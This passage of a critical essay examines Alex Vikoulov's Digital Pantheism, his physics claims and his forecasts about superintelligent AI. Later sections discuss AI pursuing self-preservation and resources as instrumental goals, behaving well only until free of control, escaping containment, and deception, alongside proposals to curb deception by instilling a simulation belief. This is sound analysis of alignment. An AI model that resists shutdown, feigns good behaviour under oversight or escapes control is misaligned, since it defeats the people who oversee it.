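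Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) ran three more replications with 26,483 participants, reported in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*. The first found no precognition, with a hint that participants did slightly worse than chance. The second found the same small shortfall, with participants right 49.65% of the time, but it disappeared in the third and largest, where they were right 50.07% of the time. These studies don't prove that nobody can sense the future, but Bem's curtain result can't be used as evidence in an argument about the origin of the universe.

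Vikoulov also cites the quantum eraser, a variation on the two-slit experiment. In the delayed-choice version, which Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues published in 2000, each photon that passes through the slits produces an entangled pair, two photons whose measurement results are linked. One goes to a detector that serves as the screen. Its partner takes a longer route and arrives later, at a detector that either reveals which slit the original photon went through or erases that information. If researchers pick out only the photons whose partners reached an erasing detector, stripes appear. It looks as if the later erasure changed what happened at the screen.

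But the stripes appear only after sorting. There are two erasing detectors, and the photons paired with each form stripes that fill the gaps in the other set. In idealised form, the brightness at each point on the screen is:

Partners at the first detector: 1 + cos φ

Partners at the second detector: 1 − cos φ

Both sets together: 2

The total is the same everywhere, so there are no stripes. The screen shows the same smooth blur whether the partner photons reveal the slits or erase the record, so nobody watching it could learn anything about a later choice. The experiment gives no sign of a message to the past, and standard quantum theory predicts the correlation in the results without any backward influence.

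Einstein's relativity doesn't supply one either. The "block universe" view that Vikoulov mentions holds that past, present and future all exist, but this doesn't imply that later events cause earlier ones. His "Universal Causal Diamond" doesn't show that they do either. In physics, a causal diamond is the region that an observer can both influence after one event and receive signals from before another. The cone that points back in time from the later event contains whatever could have affected that event, but Vikoulov reads it as the later event affecting the past.

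### Strominger, Tipler and the end of the universe

Vikoulov twice attributes to the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger the claim that the universe originates at an Omega Point in the far future. Two papers Strominger published in 2001 contain ideas that sound a little like this. *The dS/CFT Correspondence* proposed that a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating has an exactly equivalent description with one dimension fewer and no gravity. That description naturally sits on a boundary in the infinite future or past. *Inflation and the dS/CFT Correspondence* speculated that cosmic history corresponds to how this lower-dimensional theory changes between coarse and fine scales.

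The idea that a boundary at the end of time encodes what happens before it is a respectable conjecture. Even if it is correct, an equivalent description of events at the boundary wouldn't mean that the boundary causes them. Neither paper is about a conscious universe or an Omega Point.

Vikoulov also cites Strominger for the figure of 10^10^123 bits of entropy at the Omega Point. That looks like Roger Penrose's well-known estimate of the number of states available to the universe. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of states, so it should be closer to 10^123 bits.

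Tipler does offer a mechanism in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He supposed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse. The collapse would be uneven, and the resulting temperature differences would power computers that ran faster and faster as the end approached. If one thought takes a second, the next half a second, the next a quarter, and so on, infinitely many thoughts fit into two seconds. Beings in the universe's last moments would therefore experience an endless life and have enough computing power to simulate everyone who had ever lived.

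Four years later, two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. If the acceleration continues, there will be no collapse and no Omega Point of Tipler's kind. Tipler has since suggested that life will reverse the expansion by annihilating ordinary matter on a vast scale, through a process nobody has observed. Results from the DESI galaxy survey in 2024 and 2025 hinted that the acceleration may be weakening, which makes the distant future less certain, though a weaker acceleration doesn't amount to a collapse. Vikoulov notes in his 2019 essay that David Deutsch's version of the theory assumes a contracting universe, but he doesn't mention the evidence against contraction.

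Another difficulty is that Vikoulov describes the end, the Omega Singularity, as the moment of both maximum entropy and maximum "computational density and complexity". At maximum entropy, nothing is hotter or more ordered than anything else, so no usable energy is left to run a computer.

### What serious physics and logic can offer him

Some physicists and philosophers take retrocausality seriously, and Vikoulov cites two of them. Matthew Leifer and Matthew Pusey (2017), in *Is a time symmetric interpretation of quantum theory possible without retrocausality?*, start from the fact that certain quantum experiments have the same statistics when run in reverse. They prove that, under some further assumptions, the underlying reality can share this symmetry only if the future influences the past. One assumption is that a system's own properties carry any connection between how an experimenter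 prepares it and what a later measurement finds.

This result is conditional, so a physicist can accept the proof and conclude instead that the underlying reality isn't symmetric in time. Vikoulov leaves out this option when he reports the result as a theory that entanglement is "action back in time". Retrocausal models must also match ordinary quantum predictions, so nobody can use the backward influence to send even a message. A mind that designs its own past would have to send back far more information than that.

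The idea of a universe that simulates itself also has respectable support. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert (2024) proves that it is mathematically possible for us to be in a simulation that we are running. He assumes that the laws of physics are computable and that the universe can support a fully general computer. His proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use a complete copy of its own code. A computer inside a universe could therefore run a program that simulates the whole universe, including that computer.

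The proof rebuts the objection that self-simulation is simply contradictory. But Wolpert's computer doesn't create its own universe, and it doesn't need to be conscious. He finds that there would be two identical instances of us, and that asking which is real is meaningless. Vikoulov instead describes a single universe whose last stage creates its first.

A loop of that kind may be logically consistent too. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that causal loops are possible. On his account, each event in the loop is caused by another event in it, but nothing explains the loop as a whole. Vikoulov offers his loop to explain where the universe came from. If Lewis is right, that loop could exist, but nothing would explain why it does.

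### Is it God, and is it pantheism?

A simulator might have many of God's traditional powers. In *Reality+*, David Chalmers grants that one could have created our world, know everything that happens in it and be able to change any of it. He still doesn't think it would be a god, because a god must be worthy of worship and creating a universe doesn't make a being worthy of it. Vikoulov could answer that his simulator is our own highest self, not a separate engineer. But that makes it stranger to speak of worship, and it doesn't make the simulator good.

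Vikoulov's claim that God projects all possible timelines makes God's goodness harder to defend. He writes that God needs "each and every life of any possible living creature". Taken literally, that includes every possible life of torture. Theologians usually try to explain why a good God would permit some suffering, but this God has to produce every possible kind. Vikoulov says that events happen "for good reason from the God's eye view", but he doesn't say what the reason could be.

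Vikoulov may not have coined the name "Digital Pantheism". *33 Crucial Terms Every Futurist, Transhumanist and Philosopher Should Know Going Forward* (Vikoulov, 2019) includes it in a glossary of "newly-introduced" terms. That is poor evidence that the term was new, because the glossary also includes "coopetition", the subject of a well-known 1996 business book, and "noogenesis", a word Teilhard used.

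Whether the view is pantheism depends on what "the universe" means. If it means the world we live in, the view is panentheism rather than pantheism, because that world is only one of the timelines in God's mind and God is more than it. Vikoulov allows that label. If "the universe" means every possible timeline together, God might be identical with the whole, and the view could count as pantheism. His statement that "God" and "existence" are synonyms fits the second reading.

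The conclusion of his 2017 essay fits neither comfortably. There he describes an all-powerful, all-knowing being "whose motives are unfathomable", which sounds much more like the God of the monotheistic religions. But earlier in the essay he had explained the motive, saying that the whole divides itself into separate beings to have experiences.

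## What he expects superintelligent AI to be and do

In an excerpt from his book *THEOGENESIS* (2021), posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Vikoulov writes that many achievements in information engineering may last forever and end up in "the internal architecture of 'God.'" His predictions about AI follow from his wider claims that minds are computations, that small minds combine into larger ones, and that evolution leads to a universal mind.

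### Whether AI will be conscious

In his June 2017 essay, Vikoulov says he is inclined to ascribe inner experience to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, though he expects that experience to be very different from ours. He describes intelligence as a system of algorithms, and thinks that such a system eventually becomes aware of itself as it grows more complex. He therefore doesn't expect intelligence to be separated from consciousness, and he dismisses the worry that people who merge with machines might no longer have minds.

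He also says that AIs must have bodies to deal with the world as people do. The most capable systems today are mostly language models without bodies. He doesn't say whether a simulated body would be enough, but it ought to be, given his view that physics and a simulation of physics are the same thing.

This account is hard to reconcile with his idealism. If consciousness is the basis of everything, complex algorithms can't produce it. He could answer that they produce only self-awareness, or a separate point of view inside the universal mind, but then he needs a reason to think that a computer would have its own point of view. Bernardo Kastrup, an idealist philosopher who trained as a computer engineer, sees no such reason. He holds that a living, metabolising body is what a separate mind looks like from the outside, and a computer doesn't have such a body. An idealist can therefore deny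 that AI will ever be conscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without idealism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues that people expect intelligence and consciousness to go together partly because they do in humans. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, which he thinks depends on being a living organism. If so, AI on its current path could become far more intelligent without experiencing anything, though Seth finds machine consciousness more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

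Vikoulov (2025), in *Artificial and Hybrid Superintelligence as a New Kingdom of Life*, calls AI an emerging form of life based on "information architectures" instead of carbon. Calling it that doesn't answer Seth, who is talking about metabolism and the work a body does to keep itself alive, because a language model does neither.

David Chalmers's 1995 thought experiment is a better reply. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves the same throughout and still says that colours look as vivid as ever. If experience required biology, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement without the person noticing. Chalmers finds that hard to believe, and concludes that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. Seth doubts that a chip could do everything a living cell does. But even if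 Chalmers is right, his argument covers only machines organised like a brain. An AI can match people on a task through quite different internal steps, so Vikoulov can't use the argument to show that all human-level AI will be conscious.

### Raising AI among people

Vikoulov wrote in 2017 that AGIs will have to learn by doing and by "sharing mental space with humans, just like our children". In 1950, Alan Turing similarly suggested building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) build on Turing's "child machines" to propose that people parent AI, gradually giving up control as it develops. They think AI might become a subject with moral status, and that strategies based on control and containment therefore fall short. Vikoulov's remark is much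 vaguer, since he doesn't say how much freedom a young AI should have or what it would have to do to earn more.

Upbringing works partly because children are born disposed to seek their parents' attention and approval. There is no reason to expect an AI to have these dispositions unless somebody puts them there. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated the likely differences between human and AI psychology as a central part of the design problem. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from human writing, which is a point in Vikoulov's favour, but a model can describe what people value without acting on it. Parents also have years of being stronger and better informed than their child, and those raising a superintelligence might not have that long.

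Vikoulov calls these future AIs our "Mind Children", the title of a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec expected machine descendants to displace biological humans and was fairly content with the idea. Vikoulov doesn't want that. In his 2021 book on the Cybernetic Singularity, he contrasts his preferred future with an "AI Singularity" in which humanity is "hastily retired as a senescent parent".

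He also predicts in the 2017 essay that if people give conscious AIs human values, "some kind of techno-faith will inexorably emerge". He calls organised religion a "Morality Technology" that has served people more or less well, and cites Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines will go to church, meditate and pray. He doesn't say what the new faith would teach, whether its believers would be people, machines or both, or why it must emerge. Parents don't need theology to teach children not to steal, and an AI developer presumably wouldn't need it to give an AI human values.

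### The Syntellect

Vikoulov accepts that machines will improve themselves, but the superintelligence he cares most about is a network that includes people. In the usual story of the singularity, by contrast, a machine becomes better than people at designing AI and then improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes this as a feedback loop that ends with a machine vastly more intelligent than any human.

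The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Cybernetic Singularity* predicts that machines and technologically enhanced people will learn to transfer knowledge instantly and share experiences directly, and that their minds will become less and less separate. Eventually a network of billions of people and superintelligent machines, along with trillions of sensors, "wakes up" as a conscious superorganism called the Syntellect. This awakening is the Cybernetic Singularity. In a passage from *The Syntellect Hypothesis* on the same page, Vikoulov says that a neuron can never equal a whole brain, but that a digital mind might grow into the larger mind it belongs to, "provided there are no insurmountable evolvability constraints". He doesn't say what such a constraint would be.

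The idea that a large group could be conscious isn't absurd. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably already conscious, because its citizens exchange information and respond to the world in many of the ways that materialists consider important in a brain. But that argument doesn't support Vikoulov's forecast very well. If ordinary connections between people are enough to make a group conscious, the awakening he predicts has already happened unnoticed. Otherwise, he needs to explain what is missing and how anyone could tell when it arrives.

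Seven years after the first edition of *The Syntellect Hypothesis*, Vikoulov calls the Syntellect, his proposed planetary mind, "a working hypothesis under active experimental validation". He says that AI has become a "cognitive co-actor" and that collective intelligence is now a measurable force, but he names no experiment. We would expect to see people working with better AI whether or not a planetary mind is forming.

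In a 2024 quotation on EcstadelicNET, his company's website, Vikoulov says the global mind will develop two thinking hemispheres, West and East. He compares them to a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI models that train against each other. One might produce fake images while the other tries to tell them from real ones, so both improve. But engineers choose both models' goals and can stop the training at any time. Nobody has that power over rival states, and their competition could just as easily lead to war or a careless race to build AI as to "balanced civilizational progress".

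### Making new worlds

In *Nearing the Simulation Singularity*, Vikoulov (2020) predicts that virtual worlds will become indistinguishable from reality around 2035, which he calls the Simulation Singularity. He expects robots the size of blood cells to produce artificial experiences from inside the nervous system sometime in the 2030s, and he expects mind uploading around 2035. He thinks people might run their own virtual universes a couple of decades later, with physics like ours or with rules they prefer.

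His reason for the date is exponential growth. He says that the price-to-performance ratio of information technology doubles roughly once a year, and that 40 doublings multiply a quantity by about a trillion. The second part is right, but the forecast depends heavily on the first:

Doubling every year from 2020 to 2035: 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times

Doubling every two and a half years: 2⁶ = 64 times

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found the slower rate for graphics processors in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022). Cheaper chips won't by themselves let anyone feel a simulated breeze. That requires a device that can safely produce the right activity in a great many nerve cells, which is a problem in biology and surgery.

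Vikoulov suggests that someone with trillions of years of virtual experience ahead might choose to forget who they are and start a new level of the game, and says this is "what has already happened" to us. Realistic virtual reality wouldn't be much evidence for that. Bostrom's argument depends on the number of simulated people, and someone who visits a virtual world through a headset, or through robots in the bloodstream, is still an unsimulated person having an artificial experience. Vikoulov's forecast would bear on Bostrom's argument only if people began to run worlds with conscious inhabitants, in large numbers. That would be strong evidence against the idea that civilisations like ours always die out before they can do this or lose interest in doing it.

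Vikoulov calls the last stage Theogenesis, the birth of a god. In the excerpt on the Lifeboat Foundation site, the Syntellect expands until it fills the universe and creates an infinite number of simulated ones. He says this resembles the familiar idea of a being that is immortal, all-knowing, all-powerful and "omnibenevolent". He reaches this conclusion by extrapolating past trends in complexity and integration. Those trends might lead to more knowledge and power, but he doesn't describe any that would lead to perfect goodness.

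### Does intelligence make a mind good?

Bostrom gave the best-known reason for doubt in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A chess program with a thousand times as much computing power will play better chess, but it won't start to care whether its opponent is enjoying the game. Bostrom also argued that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A superintelligence could therefore endanger people without disliking them, because it had another use for what they need.

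The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that developers will build a bad one. But it means Vikoulov can't infer kindness from intelligence alone. Assuming the AI is also conscious wouldn't help much, since cruel people are conscious too.

Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Vikoulov's metaphysics suggests an unusual version of this argument. If all minds are parts of one mind, then a superintelligence that harms people is harming itself, and it would be intelligent enough to know that. This is probably his best argument for expecting superintelligence to be benevolent.

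This requires Digital Pantheism to be true, and the arguments for that are weak. Even if it is true, a mind may not have the goal of looking after itself, or may rank that goal below another. Smokers know that any illness in thirty years will be their own, and they smoke anyway. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could accept that it and humanity were one being and still turn that being into paperclips.

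### The three strategies of *SUPERALIGNMENT*

By 2026 Vikoulov was treating a good outcome as something people have to work for. In its description of *SUPERALIGNMENT*, the publisher, Ecstadelic Media Group, places humanity at a crossroads between "existential risk and unprecedented opportunity" as AI approaches the ability to improve itself. The language is also more cautious than in 2017. According to the description, humans and machines *could* bring about the Syntellect and, with moral foresight, *might* achieve cooperation instead of conflict.

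The title was already in use. OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could align AI much smarter than themselves, and disbanded it the next year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with the team, describes the problem in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He warns that current ways of controlling, steering and trusting AI systems won't scale to superhuman ones.

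In its description, Vikoulov's publisher names three "converging strategies" and promises a practical engineering roadmap, but doesn't explain how any of the strategies works. Their names connect with his earlier writing.

*Ethical-emotional alignment* seems closest to his idea of bringing AIs up among people. Whether AI can feel anything presumably matters here. If Seth is right, an AI could learn to talk about compassion without feeling any, and its developers would need some other reason to trust it.

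*Control-based alignment* generally means limiting what an AI can do and keeping humans able to oversee, correct or stop it. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the AI being kind. But it fits awkwardly with Vikoulov's belief that these AIs will be conscious and are in some sense our children. Mossakowski and Grass offer one way to reconcile the two, since parents control small children and then let go. It is hard to know when to let go, because a capable AI might behave well only until it was free.

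*Merge-based alignment* is the most characteristic of the three. If people and machines become one mind, there will be no separate AI to turn against them. Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink has popularized a version of this idea, and an unsigned post on the Lifeboat Foundation page expresses the hope that merging will solve the control problem.

A fast connection to a brain may not be enough. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion. They concluded that a brain implant would run into the same limit, because the bottleneck is in the brain. The human part of a merged system might therefore have very little influence. Uploading a mind and speeding it up could remove the bottleneck, but nobody knows how to do that. Merging also leaves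 open whose values the combined mind would have. People disagree now, and a direct connection might let the most powerful party decide.

### The order of events

Merging can help only if it happens by the time an AI that people can't control arrives. The Lifeboat Foundation's *From Homo Sapiens to Holo Syntellectus* (2024) notes that Vikoulov's date for the Cybernetic Singularity, about 2045, is the one Kurzweil gave in 2005 for his own singularity. That date once seemed early to many people, but it now looks rather late for superhuman AI.

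Kurzweil himself expects AI to reach human level long before then. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts this will happen in 2029. He still expects the singularity in 2045, when he thinks people will merge with AI.

| Forecast | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level | Kurzweil | 2029 |
| Lifelike virtual worlds and mind uploading | Vikoulov | about 2035 |
| The Syntellect awakens | Vikoulov | about 2045 |
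| People run their own virtual universes | Vikoulov | about the mid-2050s |

If Kurzweil is right that AI will match people by 2029, about six years will pass before anyone can upload a mind, even on Vikoulov's schedule. That is a long time if AI can improve itself. The schedule is also very optimistic. Brain-computer interfaces have so far gone to small numbers of patients, mostly to help people with paralysis move a cursor or communicate, and uploading by 2035 would be an enormous jump from there. Merging therefore looks like a poor first line of defence.

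### Is there anything left for alignment to do?

Vikoulov wrote in 2017 that a universal mind is inevitable because it is possible. Something can be possible without being inevitable, but if his conclusion is right anyway, it may seem that nobody needs to worry about AI.

The ancient Stoics faced a similar objection, known as the lazy argument. It says that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Chrysippus replied that you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because you did. Vikoulov could similarly say of alignment that the Omega Singularity is certain and that careful work on AI is part of how it comes about.

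This is a good reply, and it makes his optimism consistent with taking AI risk seriously. It doesn't make the future safer for us, though. If the universal mind is certain to exist whatever happens on Earth, then

P(humanity survives, given the universal mind) = P(humanity survives)

because learning that a certain event will happen can't change the probability of anything else. The mind could grow from another civilisation, and Vikoulov himself asks whether Theogenesis has already happened elsewhere. It could even grow from an AI that wiped us out, since a machine that spreads through space acquiring resources is as good a candidate for a universe-wide mind as the Syntellect is.

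He might answer that the Omega Singularity is our own future self, so it can't exist unless we survive. But he also says it projects every possible timeline. Some of those presumably end with people losing control of AI, and nothing he says rules out ours being one of them.

### Other people who connect simulation and AI

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, agrees with Vikoulov that we almost certainly live in a simulation, but he expects superintelligent AI to end in catastrophe. In Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, he describes a computer scientist as a kind of applied philosopher. One of his arguments that we live in a simulation is that once realistic simulations with conscious inhabitants are cheap, he will run billions of copies of the present moment, so anyone who seems to be living in that moment is probably in a copy.

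Yampolskiy's two beliefs are in slight tension. If AI destroys humanity soon, he won't get to run his simulations. The beliefs are consistent only if someone else runs them, perhaps the AI that replaces us.

In *How to Escape From the Simulation* (2023) he argues that no one can contain a superintelligence indefinitely, so simulated beings should be able to escape from their simulation, at least with a superintelligence's help. Conversely, if escape is impossible, it should be possible to contain AI. This inference works only if containing an AI is relevantly like confining simulated beings, and it may not be. People would be trying to contain something much cleverer than themselves, whereas our simulators, if there are any, might be far cleverer than anything we could build.

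A February 2026 preprint on "Simulation Theology" proposes making AI systems less deceptive by giving them the belief that they live in a simulation. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) is a letter to a possibly unfriendly AI, with reasons why exterminating humanity would not be in its interest. One argument of this kind is that the AI can't rule out being in a simulation that is testing how it treats people.

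This comes closer to a techno-faith for machines than anything in Vikoulov's free essays. It might work for a while on an AI that was unsure of its situation. But an AI that behaves well because somebody may be watching still has whatever goals it had before, and a strong motive to find out whether the belief is true. If its developers don't believe the doctrine, they would also be trying to make the AI honest by deceiving it.

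Vikoulov couldn't easily use the doctrine in this form, because it requires a simulator that is separate from the AI and may punish it, and in Digital Pantheism the AI is part of the simulator. He would have to tell the AI that the people it might harm are itself, and hope that it cared.
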